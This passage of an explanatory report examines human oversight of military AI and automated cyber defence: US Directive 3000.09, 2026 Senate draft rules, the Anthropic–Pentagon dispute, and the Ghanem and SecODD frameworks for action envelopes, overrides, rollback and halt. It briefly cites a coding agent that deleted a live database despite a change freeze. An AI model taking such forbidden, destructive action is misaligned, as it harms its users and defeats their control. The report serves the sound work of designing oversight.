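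Armies have adopted independent checks without publishing evidence of how many errors they catch. Former and current officials told Allam that the discontinued civilian-protection programme would almost certainly have reduced casualties, but this is informed opinion, not a measurement. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. These could help if they draw on new images or public records, but a program that rereads the same outdated database will probably reach the same wrong answer. Officers may then check less carefully because they assume the software has already checked.

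Other remedies are still proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants suppliers to demonstrate reliability and disclose known weaknesses before they win a contract. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would come too late for the first victims, but it could prevent a second strike based on the same faulty data.

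Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision. Armies could start by inserting known errors into target lists during exercises and recording how many their reviewers catch at different review speeds. Those measurements would replace the invented numbers in the table.

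## United States approval rules and suppliers' contract limits

An officer who supervises a weapon usually had no part in deciding how it picks targets, what appears on the screen, or whether there is a way to stop it. In the American armed forces, Directive 3000.09 governs those decisions. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and published a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), in January 2023.

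The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some weapons need two rounds of approval from three senior officials. A weapon that passes both rounds may select and attack targets, including people, with nobody supervising it. The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though people often describe it in those ways.

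### How the directive classifies weapons

The classification depends on who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. The weapon may find and track objects, rank them, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. A drone that uses terminal guidance to reach an object its pilot selected is semi-autonomous.

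Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classes a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its crew follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. The same missile would function as an autonomous weapon if it were fired into an area where nobody had chosen a target. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon this way without the approval an autonomous weapon would need.

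An *autonomous* weapon can select its own targets. If an operator can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", the weapon is also *operator-supervised* and can qualify for some exemptions.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber tools, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles, or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters in light of the Minab strike because it probably exempts Maven, which does not fire weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal that would require guidelines for AI that recommends or influences decisions to use force, including software for developing targets.

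### Duties that apply to every covered weapon

Semi-autonomous and exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's standards for design, testing and legal review. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. This requirement protects against a weapon that strays outside its orders, but not against orders that are too broad. A commander who deliberately sends a radar-seeking munition to search 900 square kilometres for six hours complies with this rule, even if nobody has checked most of the area for civilians.

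The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, report the machine's status, and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After software changes, they must check that safety features still work.

The directive sets no pass mark for these tests, leaving the permitted error rate to the officials who run each programme and those who oversee its testing. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and officials must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive states that this does not mean never attacking, which is fair because a weapon that never fires would be useless.

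### Which weapons need senior review

A flow chart in the directive contains four questions, slightly simplified here:

1. Does an earlier approval already cover the weapon, or will the military use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, in order to defend a crewed vehicle, ship or base against an attack that is very fast or comes in overwhelming numbers?
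3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, in order to defend a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

If the answer to all four questions is no, the weapon needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Otherwise, it goes through the ordinary purchasing process.

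Suppose the Navy orders a new ship's gun that works like Phalanx. The gun selects its own targets and has no earlier approval, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is probably yes, because the ship has a crew, incoming missiles are equipment and arrive within seconds, and an operator can switch the gun off. The gun is therefore probably exempt. However, it may not count as operator-supervised, because its crew probably cannot prevent the first wrong shot. Officials would have to consider one such shot acceptable, which is easier to justify in mid-ocean than beside an airport.

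A munition like the Harpy is autonomous because its operator chooses a type of radar, which does not count as a specific target group. No exemption applies because the munition seeks out radars instead of defending a ship or vehicle, and it explodes.

Before formal development, the munition needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the design allows for human judgment and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They must also check that its target selection accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. For a Harpy, that should include the risk of diving on a radar on a school roof. The design must also resist tampering, and the munition needs a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review.

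Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the officials require results instead of the plans they accepted earlier. Testers must have assessed the munition in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. Crews must have adequate training, lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in how or where the munition operates.

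The approval covers only the weapon that the officials reviewed. The Air Force must repeat both reviews if a later change, such as adding trucks to the munition's targets or using it in towns instead of on the open sea, makes the weapon "substantially" different. A series of small software updates could avoid new reviews because no single update seems substantial, even if together they change the weapon's behaviour considerably.

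The exemption in the third question is surprisingly broad. A weapon defending a crewed ship can skip senior review only if it is responding to a very fast or overwhelming attack, but a weapon defending an uncrewed vessel does not have to meet that condition. "Materiel", the directive's word for equipment, describes the object attacked, whether or not people are inside. Read literally, the exemption would let a supervised weapon sink a crewed boat to protect a robotic one without either senior review, although the ordinary legal and testing rules would still apply.

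The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. Under the defense act for 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress which weapon each waiver covers, why it was granted and how long it is expected to last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

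The 2023 revision kept the basic structure and the phrase about human judgment. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded Stop Killer Robots, reviewed the changes with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and welcomed a new requirement that designs limit attacks by area and other conditions as well as by time. The revision also specifies which modifications require a new review. This partly addresses the complaint that early armed drones escaped scrutiny because the military had first deployed them unarmed for surveillance. Other additions include a working group to advise the reviewers, the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, and the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

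Some wording became weaker. The drafters replaced the 2012 text's aim to "ensure" that weapons were robust with a call for "sufficient confidence". They also removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", but Human Rights Watch would have kept it.

Human Rights Watch's fear that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" could let officials disregard harm to bystanders seems overstated. The old definition referred to force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target, while the new one refers to force *against* them. But the new definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so harm to bystanders still counts if it exceeds what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

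### Is a review process enough?

Human Rights Watch mainly objects that the directive prohibits nothing outright. Officials may approve a weapon that targets people, and the deputy secretary may waive their review. The text does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover police, border forces, or the CIA, which has actively taken part in armed drone operations.

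Outsiders also cannot tell how strict the reviews are. In 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. In January 2023 an official declined to say whether this had changed. The armed forces may have avoided weapons that would need review, or they may have kept finding ways to classify new weapons as exempt. Publishing the number of requests, approvals and refusals would help distinguish these explanations without revealing how any weapon works.

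Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, defends it as a way to make decisions about weapons that nobody had yet designed. In *Army of None* (2018), he explains that it let developers proceed with familiar kinds of weapons and sent anything new to senior officials, without prescribing their decisions. Before then, developers had no clear policy on what they could build.

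A review procedure is useful because an engineer who knows that a munition will face questions about its search area can design for them from the start, and because a fixed list of banned weapons might miss a dangerous one that nobody had imagined. Neither reason explains why the procedure should contain no prohibitions, since the directive could forbid weapons that target people and still send every other new weapon to the same officials. Those who want flexibility would answer that an enemy might one day make such weapons necessary, but the deputy secretary can already waive rules in an emergency.

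In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them, because the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The Senate committee's draft

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues for a statute mainly because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote and because the phrase about human judgment has no definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on AI and autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill for 2027. Most of the language came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous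 Weapons Rules* (2026).

The draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require that autonomous weapons and military AI:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

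The first three requirements could be stricter than the directive, which lets officials approve a weapon that nobody can contact, depending on how they are interpreted. An operator cannot take manual control of a Harpy flying without a radio link, but lawyers might argue that a timer that ends its flight is a way to terminate the operation.

Records of targeting logic would help investigators most when the software follows written rules. If a system has learned from data, its records can show what the sensor detected, how the software classified it and with what confidence, but may not show why. A munition also destroys its records when it explodes, unless it has transmitted them first.

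The draft would also create a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision, because the armed forces have published little about how often supervisors catch errors. Near misses are especially informative because they are errors that somebody caught. But units will report them only if commanders do not treat every report as grounds for punishment.

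The committee's central standard is still vague. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the bill would effectively prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which repeats the directive's undefined phrase. The Coons–Reed bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) is meant to make this standard more exact. It would have the defense secretary assign each system a level of human judgment according to the risks to American personnel and civilians, but would leave the choice of level to the secretary.

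The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". A separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines that phrase as an ability, so an operator who has the ability but approves every target without reviewing it might still meet the standard.

The clearest prohibition would bar anyone from using the technology for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This goes further than the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi because it would be binding American law. But it covers only the final decision. Software could still choose targets for nuclear weapons, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. It could also report an incoming attack, and a false report might persuade a president to launch.

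The committee approved the whole defense bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). On 14 July, a motion to open debate in the full Senate failed because it received 50 votes to 46 and needed 60, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text that drew on both bills, though Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported continuing differences between the chambers. The June rules will have legal force only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

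### The push for faster adoption

While Congress debated limits, the Trump administration was trying to get autonomous weapons into service sooner. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "AI Acceleration Strategy" aims to make the military an "AI-first" force, according to Lawfare. In June, the president directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI more quickly (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

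According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems in July, who reports directly to senior leadership. A November memo is meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The largest change is a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth announced it on 30 September. The Pentagon's target dates are 7 January for sending the president its choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to a 30 November memo reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress must authorise a new combatant command,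 but under the memo the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

Faster purchasing does not by itself weaken the directive. The testing duties apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon, and "fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a service cannot avoid review by calling a weapon experimental and then using it in war. The directive also covers every combatant command, which would include the new one. A single headquarters could also improve safety by applying one standard to drones that several services now buy separately.

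There may be no one with the time and independence to enforce the rules. The new command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces, and its leaders want to discuss purchasing powers with Congress. A commander with that mission will see the effects of drone delays every day, but may never hear about the accident that a longer test would have prevented.

The usual counterweight is the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. The Senate draft would add to its duties, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. If the office's capacity fell in proportion while the number of autonomous weapons doubled, each weapon would get a sixth of the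 attention it gets now. Automated tests and simulation could make up part of the loss, but people would still have to check that the simulations resemble real combat.

Shortening reviews and shrinking the testing office together is worse than doing either alone. Well-funded testers can still find serious faults in a short review, and a small office can do good work if it has enough time. But a small office facing many urgent requests will probably approve weapons on less evidence, much as overloaded reviewers approve more wrong targets.

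### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can limit what the military does with its product by refusing to sell it for certain uses. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon's policy required suppliers to permit "any lawful use".

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's case. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracies, and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become vital too. But he said the leading models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

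Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. By their own accounts, then, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who would decide how Claude could be used if the Pentagon's plans changed, not about any weapon it already planned to build with Claude.

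The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for some of them. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. The war with Iran began a day later, and American forces kept using Claude with Maven.

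Anthropic sued in two federal courts in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and choose a more permissive supplier. The Pentagon had also made a designation under a separate law, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it while considering Anthropic's challenge. Both rulings were interim and concerned how the government may treat a supplier after a dispute. Neither gave a company the right to impose its terms on the Pentagon.

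OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. The published language allows use for all lawful purposes but bars the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". This resembles Anthropic's limit but depends on rules outside the contract. Directive 3000.09, which the agreement cites, contains no general requirement for human control, so the clause would restrict very little for many weapons.

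A firmer limit in the agreement is that OpenAI's models run in data centres, not on the weapons themselves. A drone that must work without a link therefore cannot rely on them, though they could still choose targets for drones that remain connected.

### Should a company set such limits?

The best argument for supplier limits is that a manufacturer often knows better than its customers where a product is unreliable. Aircraft makers publish limits on speed and load, and nobody regards this as interference in military command. Anthropic's clause on weapons was partly a limit of this kind, because Amodei based it on what current models could do and left open the possibility that later ones would be good enough.

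The comparison with aircraft is weaker when the parties disagree about the evidence. An air force can test an aircraft and decide to accept more risk than the maker recommends, but under a contract that forbids a use outright, the company has the final decision even if the military's tests go well. The two sides could instead have agreed in advance on a test and an outside body to judge the results. The Pentagon's testing office would be an obvious candidate if it had the staff.

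Companies may also have moral reasons for refusing. Citizens are generally free to choose their work, and "any lawful use" offers limited reassurance when so few laws cover autonomous weapons and a department can rewrite its own policy. On the other hand, voters cannot remove a company's directors as they can a government. If one supplier is allowed to forbid the use of its products in autonomous weapons, another could forbid their use in aiding an ally it dislikes. Commanders also cannot stop mid-operation for lawyers to interpret a contract.

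These objections are strongest against a company that changes its terms or cuts off service after the military has come to depend on it. They are much weaker against one that states its limits before signing, because the government can then buy elsewhere. Competition also limits what a supplier can achieve by refusing. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after employee protests. The project continued with other suppliers, and eight years later Maven was helping to prepare targets in Iran. An army can also run a model whose files anyone may download, with no supplier in a position to object.

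A supplier's refusal can still influence the law. Bloomberg Law's headline attributes the Senate committee's proposed restrictions to fears about the Anthropic dispute, and the restrictions address both uses that Anthropic had excluded. A statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, which a contract with one company cannot do. But the committee's wording on weapons is looser than Anthropic's, so officials could approve an autonomous weapon that meets the committee's test of "appropriate" judgment but that Anthropic would refuse to supply with AI.

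Enforcement is difficult in either case. A supplier may not be able to see how the military uses its model on a classified network. If it discovers a breach, its main remedies are to end the contract or sue, and neither helps someone the weapon has already hit. Keeping the model off the weapon, or giving an independent inspector access to the usage records, would do more to prevent a breach than a stronger promise in the contract.

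## Which actions automated network defence may take alone

Directive 3000.09 and its review process do not cover cyber tools, so the organisation that runs a network usually decides what security software may do there without human approval. Unlike a weapons designer, the organisation can often let the software act first and undo the action if it was a mistake.

### From log entry to playbook

Computers and applications keep logs of events such as sign-ins, file changes and network connections. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers these logs, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity on that network, and raises an alert if something looks unusual. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform can then run a *playbook*, a prepared sequence of responses to a given kind of event. For example, a playbook for ransomware, which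 encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, might start when a program renames hundreds of files in a minute. It could then open a case for an analyst, end the user's session and disconnect the computer from the network.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), written with the American cyber agency CISA and other partners, explains how detection can fail. If an organisation collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, which manage user accounts, the software cannot detect an attack on the other two. Establishing a baseline of normal activity takes at least several weeks, and if an intruder is already inside, the software may learn to treat the intrusion as normal. It may also mistake ordinary work for an attack and isolate the system doing it. The centre therefore considers SOAR platforms, which automate responses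 to detected threats, usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an experienced security team or have only just set up their log analysis.

Organisations accept these risks because attacks move quickly. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many American incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The agents use familiar methods, but faster and against more targets. According to security firms' figures for 2025, cited in the FBI's *COUNTERSHIFT 01*, criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached, and in the fastest quarter of one firm's cases, data theft began within 72 minutes. The FBI advises organisations to decide in advance which protections act on their own. Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026) reports that CISA has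 also urged advance authorisation.

Twenty-nine minutes is still far longer than a warship's crew has to stop a missile, and it is enough for an analyst on duty to read an alert and isolate a laptop. The figures therefore support automatic action most strongly where nobody is on duty at night, or where alerts arrive faster than staff can read them.

### What a mistake would cost

The table ranks common responses by the harm each would do if there were no attack. The order is approximate.

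| Response | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Raise an alert | An analyst loses time, and many false alerts can hide a real one |
| Block one internet address for a set period | Some legitimate users cannot connect until the block expires |
| End a user's session | One person must sign in again and may lose unsaved work |
| Isolate an employee's computer | One person cannot work normally until the isolation ends |
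| Disable an employee's account | One person loses email, files and applications on every device |
| Freeze a service account, which programs use to reach other systems | Every program that relies on the account may fail |
| Isolate a server | Everyone who uses its services loses them |
| Revoke every account's credentials | The whole organisation is locked out, perhaps including the staff who would reverse the mistake |

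A single fault in an automated defence can lock legitimate users out at many organisations at once. In April 2025 this happened with Microsoft's Entra ID, a service that manages sign-ins. A new tool had wrongly flagged users' passwords as stolen, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, and Microsoft blamed an internal logging error. One administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* had about half a dozen blocked accounts, so the damage at any one organisation could be modest.

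The harm also depends on the target. Isolating one server may inconvenience a small team, while isolating the only server that translates internet names into addresses can stop almost everything. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a research design for a security agent, accounts for this by first testing each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network. When working alone, the agent may take only reversible actions, such as ending a session, and must prepare a script to reverse each one. A person must authorise wiping data or destroying a credential. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a similar division, in which analysts receive any playbook with a high projected impact and the software runs the rest. Both designs depend on accurate forecasts, and a simulated network that omits a connection will not show the failure caused by cutting it.

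Commercial products already take actions from the lower rows of the table on their own. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Defender software can link signals from email, accounts and devices into a single incident, identify what the attacker controls, and then disable the accounts or contain the devices. Microsoft reports that its detectors are right in at least 99% of containment actions and that security staff can undo every action. Customers can exclude accounts and devices, but Microsoft advises against it because exclusions weaken the protection. If a hospital excludes its drug-records server, a false alarm will not cause Defender to contain the server, but Defender also will not automatically contain an intruder who reaches it.

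### Approval in advance

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) is mainly concerned that AI models now write, defend and test software, and that models trained on similar data tend to miss the same flaws. Ghanem's general rule is therefore that people should keep control of what the system is for, answer for the results and be able to stop it. They need not approve every action, because approval becomes a formality if requests arrive faster than staff can read them.

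For decisions that cannot wait, Ghanem has an accountable person approve a class of actions in advance, called an "action envelope". An action belongs in the envelope only if the organisation can undo it within a tolerable time. The software takes these actions at once, a supervisor can stop it, and staff check a sample afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the software may not take it.

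Reversibility matters most because, in Ghanem's words, it "converts an error into a cost". Ghanem gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025, although its users had declared a freeze on changes. A backup limited the damage.

Four other criteria affect how much autonomy software gets for an action: how serious a mistake would be, how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind the decision. Ghanem applies them using five levels of autonomy, from manual work (L0) to full autonomy (L4). Software may rank alerts at L4, since ranking changes nothing on the network. It may block an address at L3, inside an envelope, if the block expires automatically. It may also isolate a live server at L3, but only if the server can be restored automatically and staff have tested the restoration.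 Otherwise, a person must approve each isolation (L2). An accountable owner must decide whether to retrain the detection software, because an attacker may have planted misleading data in what it learns from.

The detailed rule is looser than the principle. To reach L3, an urgent action must be highly reversible *or* highly verifiable. Suppose a reliable tool identifies known malware on a disk, and the software has seconds to wipe the disk before the malware spreads. Wiping the disk is verifiable and urgent, so it could qualify, although nobody can undo it without a backup. This conflicts with Ghanem's own definition of the envelope. Requiring reversibility in every case would remove the conflict, but in some emergencies the software could then only isolate the computer.

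Ghanem also predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample from a well-limited set will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. This is plausible because reviewers catch little in a few seconds, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. Checking afterwards is also too late for anyone a mistaken action has already harmed, so the prediction matters only where the harm is small or repairable.

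### SecODD's operating envelope

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, turn the idea of an envelope into a formal scheme. They adapt it from self-driving cars, whose makers declare an "operational design domain", the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. For network defence, they define four sets:

- **A**, the classes of asset, such as laptops, accounts and parts of the network;
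- **T**, the periods of time, such as normal operation or maintenance;
- **D**, the levels of data sensitivity;
- **P**, the possible responses, such as alerting, isolating or revoking.

One member from each set makes a combination, for example (test laptop, normal operation, internal data, isolate). The envelope is the collection of combinations that the organisation authorises:

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P.

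Authorising combinations of asset, period, data sensitivity and response is more precise than keeping a separate list for each. Suppose there are two classes of asset, two periods, two levels of sensitivity and four responses, giving 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. An organisation could let the software observe and alert everywhere (16 combinations) but throttle and isolate only test laptops with internal data during normal operation (2 more). The software could then act alone in 18 of the 32.

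Kang and colleagues give a sample envelope for a company, simplified here:

| | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers not used for live services; test accounts | Live access roles; customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, deployments, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
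| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials throughout the organisation; change policy across several customers' systems |

Some "outside" actions are still allowed with human approval. Two people can approve an action on a customer-facing service, and someone can authorise access to sensitive data in advance. If the software has no current information about planned changes, it may only give advice. This is a safer default than the one in Arkin's ethical governor, where a missing fact about a nearby hospital left the prohibition inactive. But an attacker could switch off automatic containment by blocking the feed of planned changes.

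An exception rule, written Φ(ω, c), lets the envelope vary with circumstances. ω is a combination and *c* is what the software can observe, such as the severity of the incident and how recently a system has confirmed that its components are trustworthy. The rule might temporarily let the software isolate a live server when there is a severe ransomware warning and a recent confirmation. The intention is clear, but the notation is faulty because it applies the rule only to combinations already in the envelope, while the example adds one from outside.

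The exception is useful in a real attack, when the live server may be what most needs protection. It is also risky, because the alarm that causes the software to relax its limits may itself be false. A recent confirmation that a server's software is genuine does not show whether anyone has approved the activity on it. Organisations would do better to make the exception depend on at least one fact from another source, such as the schedule of approved work.

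### Control states and the chance to intervene

SecODD has four control states. Three of them correspond to tiers of duty that become stricter as the possible harm grows.

| Control state | What the software may do | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, advisory | Propose an action for a person to decide | Tier 1: ordinary rules for managing AI |
| s₁, reversible | Act alone if staff can reverse the action within a set time, τ_R | Tier 2: risk assessment, logging, override, rollback and safety updates |
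| s₂, high-impact | Act on advance authorisation, with a compulsory review afterwards | Tier 3: formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility, incident reports and the full "safe harbor" conditions |
| s₃, halt | Keep only a minimum of low-risk authority | No separate tier |

Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can change the software's state. The halt state is SecODD's version of a safe state.

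Kang and colleagues also want to measure whether human supervision is real. They define

P_int(sᵢ, t) = the probability that a qualified person can override the software within time τ_O, given state sᵢ and time *t*.

An organisation can estimate this from drills, staff rotas and records of response times. Suppose staff managed an override within five minutes in all 20 daytime drills but in only 10 of 20 night drills. The overall figure is 75%, but supervision fails half the time at night. Including *t* in the definition prevents an organisation from relying on the average.

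The measure depends on a sensible choice of τ_O. Software can isolate a server in a second, so a person who intervenes after five minutes can end the outage but is too late to prevent it. That may be adequate for a laptop, but for a machine that controls a patient's treatment, even a 100% chance of intervening within five minutes would be little reassurance.

### Logging, override, rollback and halt

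SecODD's four engineering duties are meant to make these promises testable.

The software must send a record of each decision to storage that it cannot alter. The record must include the alert, the model and policy versions, the confidence score and the command. An organisation passes if at least 95% of the required records are available after an incident. An organisation with 20 required records could therefore pass without the one that explains a mistake.

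Staff must be able to understand and override an action in time. The screen must show which systems the action affects, what it will do, how to reverse it, and the software's level of uncertainty. In at least 95% of cases, the override must arrive within the time limit τ_O. High-impact actions on accounts or customer-facing services also need approval from two people.

Every reversible action needs a rehearsed rollback, and every high-impact action needs a documented fallback. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority to act until staff have tested the procedure again. This may be the most useful of the four duties, because it lets staff rely on evidence from the network where the software will act instead of a supplier's assurance that an action is reversible.

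An operator must have two independent ways to halt the software. Halting it must reduce its authority without creating a new way into the network.

These duties feed into a "Mitigation Safe Harbor" with seven conditions. The organisation must:

1. declare its envelope and a list of forbidden actions;
2. arrange advance authorisation and prompt human review for high-impact actions;
3. obtain independent tests, including simulated attacks and trial runs in which the software decides but does not act;
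4. keep tamper-evident logs;
5. install safety-critical updates by the supplier's deadline;
6. rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule;
7. report incidents to a registry within 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Despite its name, the safe harbor gives no legal immunity. It organises the evidence that an organisation took proper care.

### A file migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a false alarm. During an approved migration, a program renames large numbers of files on a critical application server. Security software detects the renaming, isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes a "service principal", the service account that lets a program use other systems. This takes down a service that customers use.

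To assess how far the organisation should answer for an action *aₜ*, Kang and colleagues propose

L = α × [action outside the envelope] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [safe-harbor condition violated].

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices, and Kang and colleagues give no values for them. For illustration only, suppose that α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, and that a qualified person had a 90% chance of overriding the software in time.

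The action was outside the envelope because the software had no information about the migration. Kang and colleagues assume that the logs, override and rollback all worked, and they treat no safe-harbor condition as materially violated. The result is

L = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.53.

Almost all of this comes from the envelope, so an investigator would start with the organisation's failure to give the software information about planned work. The supplier may share responsibility if it did not test how the software handles such changes. The proposed remedies are to limit the software to giving advice when information about changes is missing, require two independent signs of ransomware before it acts, and withdraw its authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical system.

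Requiring two signs of an attack prevents more false alarms if the signs are independent. Ghanem shows that two checks miss an error together more often than their separate failure rates suggest if the same cases are difficult for both, and the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of two signs wrongly appears in 10% of large file migrations and they are independent, both appear in 1%. But rapid renaming and rapid rewriting both result from moving many files, so they might appear together in nearly 10%. Pairing either sign with a test of whether the changed files are still readable would prevent more false alarms, because a migration normally leaves files readable and encryption does not.

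Kang and colleagues make clear that L is a guide for an investigation and does not calculate damages. It contains no term for harm, so isolating a spare laptop during maintenance can score the same as shutting down a hospital's records. An organisation can also lower its score by declaring a very broad envelope, since fewer actions will then fall outside it. The required independent tests limit this only if the testers can reject the envelope itself as well as check the software's performance within it.

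### Was the response reversible?

The false alarm also shows a problem with the classification. Kang and colleagues place the software in Tier 2, for reversible actions, but the example in their definition of the high-impact state s₂ is freezing a service principal on a critical workload, which is what the software does here.

Changing the tier changes the verdict. As a Tier 3 action on a customer-facing service, the freeze would have needed advance authorisation and two approvals. If nobody had given them, the check on human oversight would fail, and so would at least one safe-harbor condition. With the same illustrative weights, the scores are:

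| Version of the case | Chance of override in time | Safe-harbor condition violated | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2, as Kang and colleagues class it | 90% | No | 0.53 |
| Tier 3, without authorisation | 90% | Yes | 0.73 |
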